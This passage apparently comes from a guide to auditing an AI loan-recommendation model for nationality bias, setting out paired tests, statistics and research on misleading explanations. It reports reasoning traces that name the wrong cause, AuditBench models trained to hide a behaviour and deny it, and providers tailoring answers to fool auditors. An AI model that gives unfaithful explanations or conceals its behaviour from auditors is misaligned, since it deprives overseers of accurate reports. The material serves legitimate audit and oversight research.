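The experiment closest to the lender's case is by Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which indirectly revealed gender because some were women's colleges. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's influence on the prediction.

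Participants were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart had a bar for gender, yet they accepted significantly fewer women than participants who saw no chart. A chart with a bar for the university instead did not help participants notice the bias, and they too accepted fewer women. The chart seems to have given participants a reason to agree with the model. Some judged the colleges as the model did and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good one.

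The researchers then told participants that the model had favored men, and told some of them which universities were women's colleges. Participants who had seen the charts now accepted more women. Compared with people who had seen neither charts nor disclosures, they were better at recognizing the bias, but their decisions were no fairer. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

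These participants were not loan officers, and the researchers had added the gender and university data to real loan records. The result is still a warning for the lender, whose officers see maps with each recommendation. The officers might notice direct discrimination from a bar for nationality without changing their decisions, and they might not even notice discrimination from a bar for place of birth. This is another reason to test them with and without the maps.

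### Readers of reasoning traces

Traces can persuade readers who cannot check the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants, in five groups of 25, earned a bonus for judging correctly whether an answer was right.

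| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for correct answers, since the trace made practically no difference to how often people accepted wrong ones. People judged wrong answers best when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

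The helpfulness ratings are more worrying for an auditor. When participants found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. They found the trace helpful in 56.5% of cases and the arguments for the answer helpful in 83.0%, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. So if an auditor feels they understand why file 17 was refused, that is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful.

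Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, looked at which errors readers notice. Each of 800 people read one chain of reasoning that led to a moral judgment about an image and a short text. The researchers had left some chains intact, and in others had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked whether the reasoning contained an error:

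| Chain of reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Removing a step raised the share of readers who reported an error by only about 24 percentage points, because some readers reported errors even in intact chains. Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read an intact chain. Across all chains, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the share of readers who reported an error to 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording.

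This matters for the lender because omissions are the type of error readers are worst at finding, and a trace that leaves out nationality has one. It may be even harder to find than the omissions in the experiment, because those chains lacked a step the argument needed, while the argument in the trace for file 17 is complete based on the missed payments alone.

AI reviewers also miss omissions more often than contradictions. The six models that Park and colleagues tested detected 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. In one comparison, a prompt that specifically asked about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the intact chains. An auditor who uses a language model to screen traces should measure both its detection rate and its false-positive rate.

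### When explanations helped

The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from a study of experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups that diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

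Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). Part of the second advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but there was no significant effect in an analysis of only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format.

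The format mattered most when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists followed its wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, a rate similar to that with little or no explanation. When it gave a list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in at least 63% of cases. Offering alternatives therefore differs from offering arguments against an answer, as in the study by Palod and colleagues.

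The radiologists could compare each step with the image and their own knowledge, while Palod's participants were chosen because they could not solve the problems. That probably explains some of the difference, but even experts do not benefit from every exhibit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

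The radiologists also had an easier question to answer than the lender's auditor. They had to decide whether a diagnosis was right, and the image contained evidence about that. The auditor needs to know whether the model would have recommended approval for an Austrian applicant, which neither the application form nor the trace can show.

### Rules for reading the lender's folder

The auditor should record a judgment before opening the maps and traces. For file 17, a short note could list which facts in the application might justify refusal, which fields need testing and what result would contradict the lender's claim. Yoo's reviewers did this when writing their reference answers. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, family doctors recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's output and decided whether to change their answers.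 The auditor can do the same to see how often the exhibits change a judgment, and in which direction.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much less once they had formed a first hypothesis. Forming a view first is therefore a disadvantage for a doctor with a good adviser. It is less of a problem for an auditor, because the lender chose the exhibits and has an interest in the outcome.

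Giving reviewers some mismatched exhibits can show whether they check what they read. Suppose a colleague prepares 40 files for the audit team and, in ten of them, replaces the saliency map with one from a similar applicant who also missed payments. The team knows that some maps are wrong but not which ones. If it accepts 27 of the 30 correct maps and eight of the ten wrong ones, the acceptance rates are 90% and 80%, so its acceptance is very weak evidence that a map belongs with its file. Ten mismatched maps give only a rough estimate, but a result like this would be enough reason to discard findings that depend on the maps. The colleague should keep a list of the mismatched maps and take them out before anyone files the audit record.

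An AI auditor can run the whole review twice, once with the right maps and once with the maps swapped between files. If it reports "no sign that nationality influenced the decision" for the same files both times, the maps contributed nothing to that finding, however often the report cites them. A reviewer who catches every mismatched map is checking whether each exhibit belongs to its file, but the real maps could still be unfaithful.

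Each finding about influence should cite a test as well as a picture. Research on website accessibility gives some idea of what testing adds. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that could operate a page, for example by pressing keys, with a model that could only inspect a screenshot and a description of the page's elements. The agents found 86% of the problems that human experts had reported, and the model found 67%. Slightly more of the agents' findings than of the model's were absent from the experts' reports, so testing did not remove the need for review.

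For file 17, the rule would change the audit report as follows, using the same invented test results as before:

| Draft finding | Picture | Test | What the auditor should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missed payments contributed to the refusal | Long bar | Without them, the probability of refusal falls from 84% to 61% | Keep the finding and cite both |
| Nationality made no difference | Short bar | With "Austria" instead of "Ghana", it falls from 84% to 42% | Replace the finding with the test result |
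| The applicant's age made no difference | Short bar | None yet | "Not tested" |

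## Running independent tests and deciding how much weight to give

In the invented results for file 17, changing "Ghana" to "Austria" cut the probability of refusal from 84% to 42%. That disproves the lender's claim for one applicant. To find out how much nationality matters across the lender's customers, the auditor has to make the same change in many files.

### Sending each application twice

Suppose the lender is Austrian and 2,000 of its 20,000 applicants are foreign citizens. The auditor draws 1,000 of their applications at random and runs each through the lender's system twice, once as submitted and once with Austrian nationality. The results are:

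| | Approved as an Austrian | Refused as an Austrian |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as a foreign citizen | 640 | 20 |
| Refused as a foreign citizen | 60 | 280 |

In 920 pairs the recommendation stayed the same. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 80. If nationality had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 40 of each kind. The test statistic is:

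(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1600 / 80 = 20

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value of 20 or more in fewer than one in 100,000. A tiny effect would also give a high value in a big enough sample, so the statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect. The net effect is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 5.7. Among 2,000 foreign applicants, that is about 80 extra refusals.

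If the split had been 22 to 20, the net effect would have been 0.2 points, with an interval from about −1.1 to 1.5. The auditor could then write that any average disadvantage was probably below 1.5 points, though this would not prove that nationality never matters.

An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants are African citizens, and the model refused 55 of them only as foreign citizens and five only as Austrians. Among the other 600 applicants, it refused five only as foreign citizens and 15 only as Austrians. African citizens would then face a disadvantage of 12.5 percentage points, while the others would have a slight advantage. The auditor should therefore decide before the test which groups to examine separately.

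Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a large scale in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using 8,373 pairs built from real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The two versions of each application differed only in the neighborhood's relative income and its share of minority residents. The researchers matched each minority neighborhood with a mostly White one that was in the same metropolitan area and had a relative income within 10% of its own. None of the prompts stated the applicant's race.

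Three of the four language models in the study refused the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the minority-neighborhood versions and 34.0% of the others. The models were small, and the applications lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. The gaps are therefore weak evidence about the lender's model. But the researchers ran 267,936 evaluations on a single processor, so cost is a weak reason not to run such tests.

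### Realistic edits and repeated runs

An edit has to change every mention of nationality, including those in attachments, and nothing else. If the form for file 17 says "Austria" but the attached passport is Ghanaian, the model may recommend refusal because the papers don't match. An Austrian also wouldn't need a residence permit, but if the permit is deleted, a change in the recommendation could come from either the new nationality or the missing permit. Comparing "Ghana" with "Canada" avoids this problem.

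Software that writes the edits can produce unlikely combinations. Arcuschin and colleagues report that theirs occasionally did, giving the example of an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test could try to pick out the edited forms from a mixture of edited and original ones. If they often succeed, the model may be able to recognize the edited forms too.

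The lender's model also varies from run to run. For file 17, the chance that the model recommends refusal only for the "Ghana" version in a single pair of runs is 0.84 × 0.58, or about 49%. The chance of the opposite result is 0.16 × 0.42, or about 7%, and the two recommendations match in the remaining 45% of cases. One pair can therefore easily miss a very large effect. McNemar's test still works for a sample of 1,000 different files with one run of each version, because random variation alone would not favor either nationality.

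To learn about a particular applicant, the auditor has to run both versions of that file many times. Those runs don't count as extra applicants, so a thousand pairs of runs of file 17 would give a precise answer about file 17 but almost no information about the other 1,999 foreign citizens.

Running some unedited applications twice also helps. If the recommendation changes in 7% of these identical pairs, most of the 80 changes in the main test probably came from random variation. The auditor then couldn't write that nationality had decided 80 applications, but the finding of a 4-point effect would be no weaker, because it depends on the imbalance between 60 and 20.

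Testing many characteristics raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 characteristics that have no effect and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Arcuschin and colleagues divided their threshold by the number of characteristics they tested. For 20 characteristics, a result would count only if chance would produce it in fewer than 0.25% of tests.

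### Names, addresses and other proxies

The lender could pass the test by deleting the nationality line from every form, but the model could still infer nationality from other information, known as *proxies*. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI mortgage agents, shows how strong such inferences can be. The researchers added a deposit to a bank statement, varied only the sender's name and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. Seven models classified deposits from English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases. In one comparison, the average gap between non-English and English names was 64.9 percentage points. A model that reads the lender's bank statements could treat a salary from an employer with a Ghanaian name as foreign income, even if the employer is in Vienna.

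The auditor can measure proxies by running several sets of pairs from the same 1,000 applications. The results might be:

| What the auditor changes | Net effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Nationality line only | 4 points |
| Applicant's name only | 3 points |
| Nationality, name, place of birth and employer's name | 9 points |

In this example, deleting the nationality line would leave much of the problem unsolved. The edits must also keep the applicant's finances the same. Monthly transfers of €300 to relatives in Accra reduce what the applicant can repay, so the auditor should change the destination but not the amount.

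Addresses are harder to handle because a neighborhood may reveal ethnicity but may also affect the value of the house that secures the loan. The paired test can show that the address changes the recommendation, but running the model again can't settle whether the lender may legally use it.

### What a paired test misses

Two versions of an application can get the same recommendation for different reasons. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral 7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both, it gave the vague reason "Other" much more often for minority neighborhoods. In the comparison for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, the rates were 51.3% and 7.7%. An applicant can hardly correct or dispute such a reason. Another model cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods, although the prompt contained no information about it. The lender's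 auditor should therefore compare the stated reasons as well as the recommendations.

A paired test of decisions can also miss a bias that is too weak to change them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compares mortgage approvals for Black and White names at each credit score level. It also compares the *decision margin*, which measures how confidently the model decides. If the lender's system always picks the more likely answer, a fall in the probability of approval from 90% to 60% would not change the decision. The same bias could still change the decision on a weaker application, or after an update. An auditor who can see the probabilities should record them.

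The test covers only the model. Loan officers might correct its bias or add their own, and the lender might offer approved foreign citizens a higher interest rate. The result also applies only to the model version and instructions that the auditor tested.

A lender might respond to a bad result by instructing its model not to discriminate. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions. One that told the model to ignore neighborhood demographics cut Llama 3.1 8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but one that gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The researchers didn't use the models' usual chat format, which may have altered how the instructions worked. Even so, an auditor should rerun the pairs after any change to the instructions rather than accept the new instruction as evidence.

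### Finding causes that nobody suspected

The auditor has to know what to change. If the model penalized applicants who used an old version of the form, a test of nationality would not reveal it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published a method in August that searches for such causes by editing prompts. They call it CHIVE, and it has four steps:

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each.
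2. Have another model read the responses, flag unexpected behavior and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Let an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the input names "max" and "min" led Google's Gemma 3 27B to misstate the range of numbers that a small program could produce. It did so in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

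Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, apart from the cost of running the model under study, so an auditor could investigate 50 puzzling refusals for around $100. But CHIVE is suited to large effects in single files. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and 30 responses are far too few to detect a shift of four points. The auditor could use CHIVE to find possible causes and a paired test to measure how much each one matters across many applicants.

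Two of the method's checks are also worth copying. A model that wasn't shown the results described what each edit had changed and flagged edits that changed several things at once. An agent then tried to reproduce each result from the description alone. About 10% of the edits failed each check.

CHIVE also found reasoning traces that named the wrong cause. A small Qwen model was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it only four times.

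### Interpretability tools and the results of edits

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the effect of an edit. *Activation oracles* answer questions about that activity, *natural-language autoencoders* describe it in sentences, and *sparse autoencoders* break it into labeled features. A predictor model received the original conversation and a proposed edit, with or without one of the tools, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior.

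The scores below are for 1,294 edits tested on Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
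| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools usually picked up both the edited detail and the behavior but not the link between them. In a sample of 479 effective edits, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only three.

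The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of deliberately altered models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behavior. Tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions and had only the milder of two kinds of training in denial. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The best tool overall needed no access to the internals. It had another model write many varied openings for the altered model to continue, and raised the success rate across all the models from 35.5% to 58.0%.

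Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the contrast. Narrow training can leave traces of an idea that isn't in the prompt, and a tool can detect those traces as anomalies. When the behavior is ordinary, its cause is in the prompt. The word "Ghana" is on the form for file 17, so a tool that detects it inside the model hasn't found anything unusual. If a vendor reports that its tool detected an implanted bias, the auditor should ask for results on biases that nobody implanted.

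The study didn't test attention maps or saliency maps. The tools could only read the model's activity, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment. The researchers accept that anyone who can run the model could make the edit and see what happens, which is the right choice for the lender's auditor. Better tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when testing whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

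### What each level of access allows

Whatever the auditor's legal powers, the practical question is what kind of access to request. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds. For the lender, they would allow the following:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Run paired tests; compare saliency bars with measured changes |
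| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Detect shifts too small to change a recommendation |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain | Recompute attention maps, randomize the model, switch off heads |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Find out which past loan decisions the lender trained on and which tests it left out of the folder |

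Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and study the mechanism behind them. But it would not make a selected attention map more faithful, and CHIVE's results suggest that reading a model's internals may add little when the auditor can already change the input. Black-box access is enough to run the main test of the claim about the nationality line. Outside-the-box access may be the most useful addition, since records of how the lender adapted its model could reveal which proxies to test.

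Companies often object that white-box access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk. Auditors can submit analyses to run on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises. They can also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This guarantee holds only if the lender runs the auditor's queries on the same system it uses for customers.

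### Stopping a provider from tailoring its answers

In the test with 60 and 20 one-sided refusals, a dishonest lender could hide the effect by changing 26 of the 2,000 answers. If it turned 26 of the 60 refusals into approvals, the split would be 34 to 20 and the statistic 3.63, just below the usual threshold.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a similar example for a test that compares approval rates between two groups. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a disparity of one percentage point. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements before the regulators could find them.

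Their solution is to hide which answers the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases.
2. The provider records its model's answer to every case and commits to those answers cryptographically.
3. The auditor retrieves a random subset through a protocol that doesn't reveal which answers it retrieved.

A provider that wants to cheat now has to change answers throughout the large set. The auditor can catch it with *canaries*, cases for which it already knows the model's real answer. If the provider changes a share s of the answers and can't recognize the canaries, the chance of catching at least one change with k canaries is:

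1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For the lender's 26 changes in 2,000 answers, s is 1.3%. The chance of detection would be 23% with 20 canaries and 48% with 50.

In calculations for data on US criminal defendants, hiding half of a racial disparity required changing 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the new protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. In a dataset whose smallest group made up 8% of cases, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. A lender with few foreign applicants could therefore still cheat with little risk of being caught unless the auditor deliberately included more of them.

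The paper's title overstates what the protocol can do, as its limitations section makes clear. The provider knows the full set of cases and can adjust its answers accordingly. In a paired test, for example, it could find the two versions of each application and give both the same recommendation. The main protection is canaries, which are applications whose earlier recommendations can be compared with the new ones. The lender's auditor could take them from recommendations the system logged before the audit was announced. Because the model's output varies, one mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, so the auditor should choose clear-cut applications or compare many.

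An auditor who can't use such a protocol can still make the pairs harder to spot by mixing them with ordinary applications and sending the two versions weeks apart. A supervisor that can apply as an ordinary customer has an even better way to find out what customers get.

### How far a reasoning trace should move the auditor

Some evidence will still come from the folder, and the auditor needs a way to judge what it adds. Suppose the auditor believes, before reading any traces, that nationality influenced 20% of the lender's refusals of foreign citizens. Planted-cue tests on the lender's form suggest that the trace is silent about nationality in 80% of cases with such an influence and in 98% of cases without it. For 1,000 refusals, this gives:

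| | Trace silent | Trace gives nationality as a reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality had an influence | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Nationality had no influence | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

Of the 944 silent traces, 784 (83%) come from refusals that nationality did not influence. A silent trace therefore raises the probability of no influence only from 80% to 83%. Of the 56 traces that give nationality as a reason, 40 come from refusals that it did influence, so a mention raises the probability of influence from 20% to 71%.

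These figures hold only if nobody chose the trace because of what it leaves out. If the lender's staff picked it from several runs for that reason, the auditor's estimate should stay at about 80%.

Real rates vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues asked models why they had given an answer and checked whether they credited a planted cue. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5-397B credited the cue in 38% of cases where it had a strong influence and 3% of those where it had little or none. With the same starting estimate of 20%, a mention would raise the probability of influence to 76%, and silence would lower it to 14%. When the cue was the user's own opinion about a moral dispute, the model never credited it, whether or not it had a strong influence, so silence gave no evidence either way. The models wrote these explanations after answering, so the figures don't carry over to the lender's traces.

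Fifty traces from one model share its habits, so an auditor can't treat them as independent tests. A lender may argue that 50 traces that don't mention nationality are far stronger evidence than one. If the auditor applied the same figures to the claim that nationality never influences the model, and multiplied the odds by 0.98 / 0.80 for each trace, odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the claim would grow to about 100,000 to 1. This calculation is wrong because it assumes the traces are independent. The 80% might mean that every biased model leaves nationality out of 80% of its traces, or that four out of five biased models never mention it and the fifth always does. If models are consistent, as in the second case, the other 49 traces add nothing to the first, and the probability stays at 83%.

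The same caution applies to exhibits of different types. If an attention map, a saliency map and a trace for file 17 all highlight the missed payments, they aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because the lender chose all three and the missed payments are the most conspicuous entry on the form.

A good paired test changes the estimate much more. If it detects 95% of influences large enough to matter and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without one, a negative result would raise the probability that no such influence exists from 80% to nearly 99%.

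### Claims, exhibits and the audit report

The table sorts the evidence by what it can support. *Adequate* means the evidence could support the claim by itself, for the version tested. *Supporting* means the evidence adds to a finding that rests mainly on something else. *Not evidence* means the auditor should reach the same conclusion without it.

| Claim | Attention map | Saliency map | Reasoning trace | Other evidence |
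|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model received the nationality line | Adequate, if genuine | Supporting | Supporting, if it repeats the entry | Stored input: adequate |
| The missed payments influenced a refusal | Not evidence, unless tests have validated the selected head | Supporting, if its bars predict measured changes | Supporting | Repeated runs without the missed payments: adequate |
| Nationality influenced a refusal | Not evidence, but a reason to test | Supporting, if its bars predict measured changes | Supporting, if it gives nationality as a reason | Repeated runs with another nationality: adequate |
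| The nationality line has no influence | Not evidence | Not evidence | Not evidence | Paired test on random files: adequate for effects large enough to detect |
| Applicants with equal finances get equal treatment | Not evidence | Not evidence | Not evidence | Paired tests that include proxies: supporting; adequate with a review of actual loan decisions |
| The check against the payroll database ran | Not evidence | Not evidence | Not evidence | System log: adequate |
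| The installment software doesn't cheat on its tests | Not evidence | Not evidence | Supporting, if the monitor's error rates are known | Running the software on other loans: adequate |
| The whole system complies with the law | Not evidence | Not evidence | Not evidence | Paired tests: supporting |

For the lender's main claim, the auditor could write:

> The lender claims that nationality does not influence its system's recommendations. We drew 1,000 applications at random from the 2,000 submitted by foreign citizens and ran each one twice through the version now in use, once as submitted and once with the nationality changed to Austrian. The system recommended refusing 60 applicants only when they were listed as foreign citizens and 20 only when they were listed as Austrian. Foreign citizenship therefore raised the rate of recommended refusals by a net 4 percentage points (95% confidence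 interval 2.3 to 5.7), which contradicts the claim. The lender also gave us attention maps, saliency maps and reasoning traces for 50 files that its staff selected. We gave them no weight as evidence that nationality had no influence, because such materials can omit factors that change the recommendation. We did not test the effect of names, birthplaces or employers, or whether loan officers correct the difference. Our finding applies only to the model version, instructions and settings listed in the annex.
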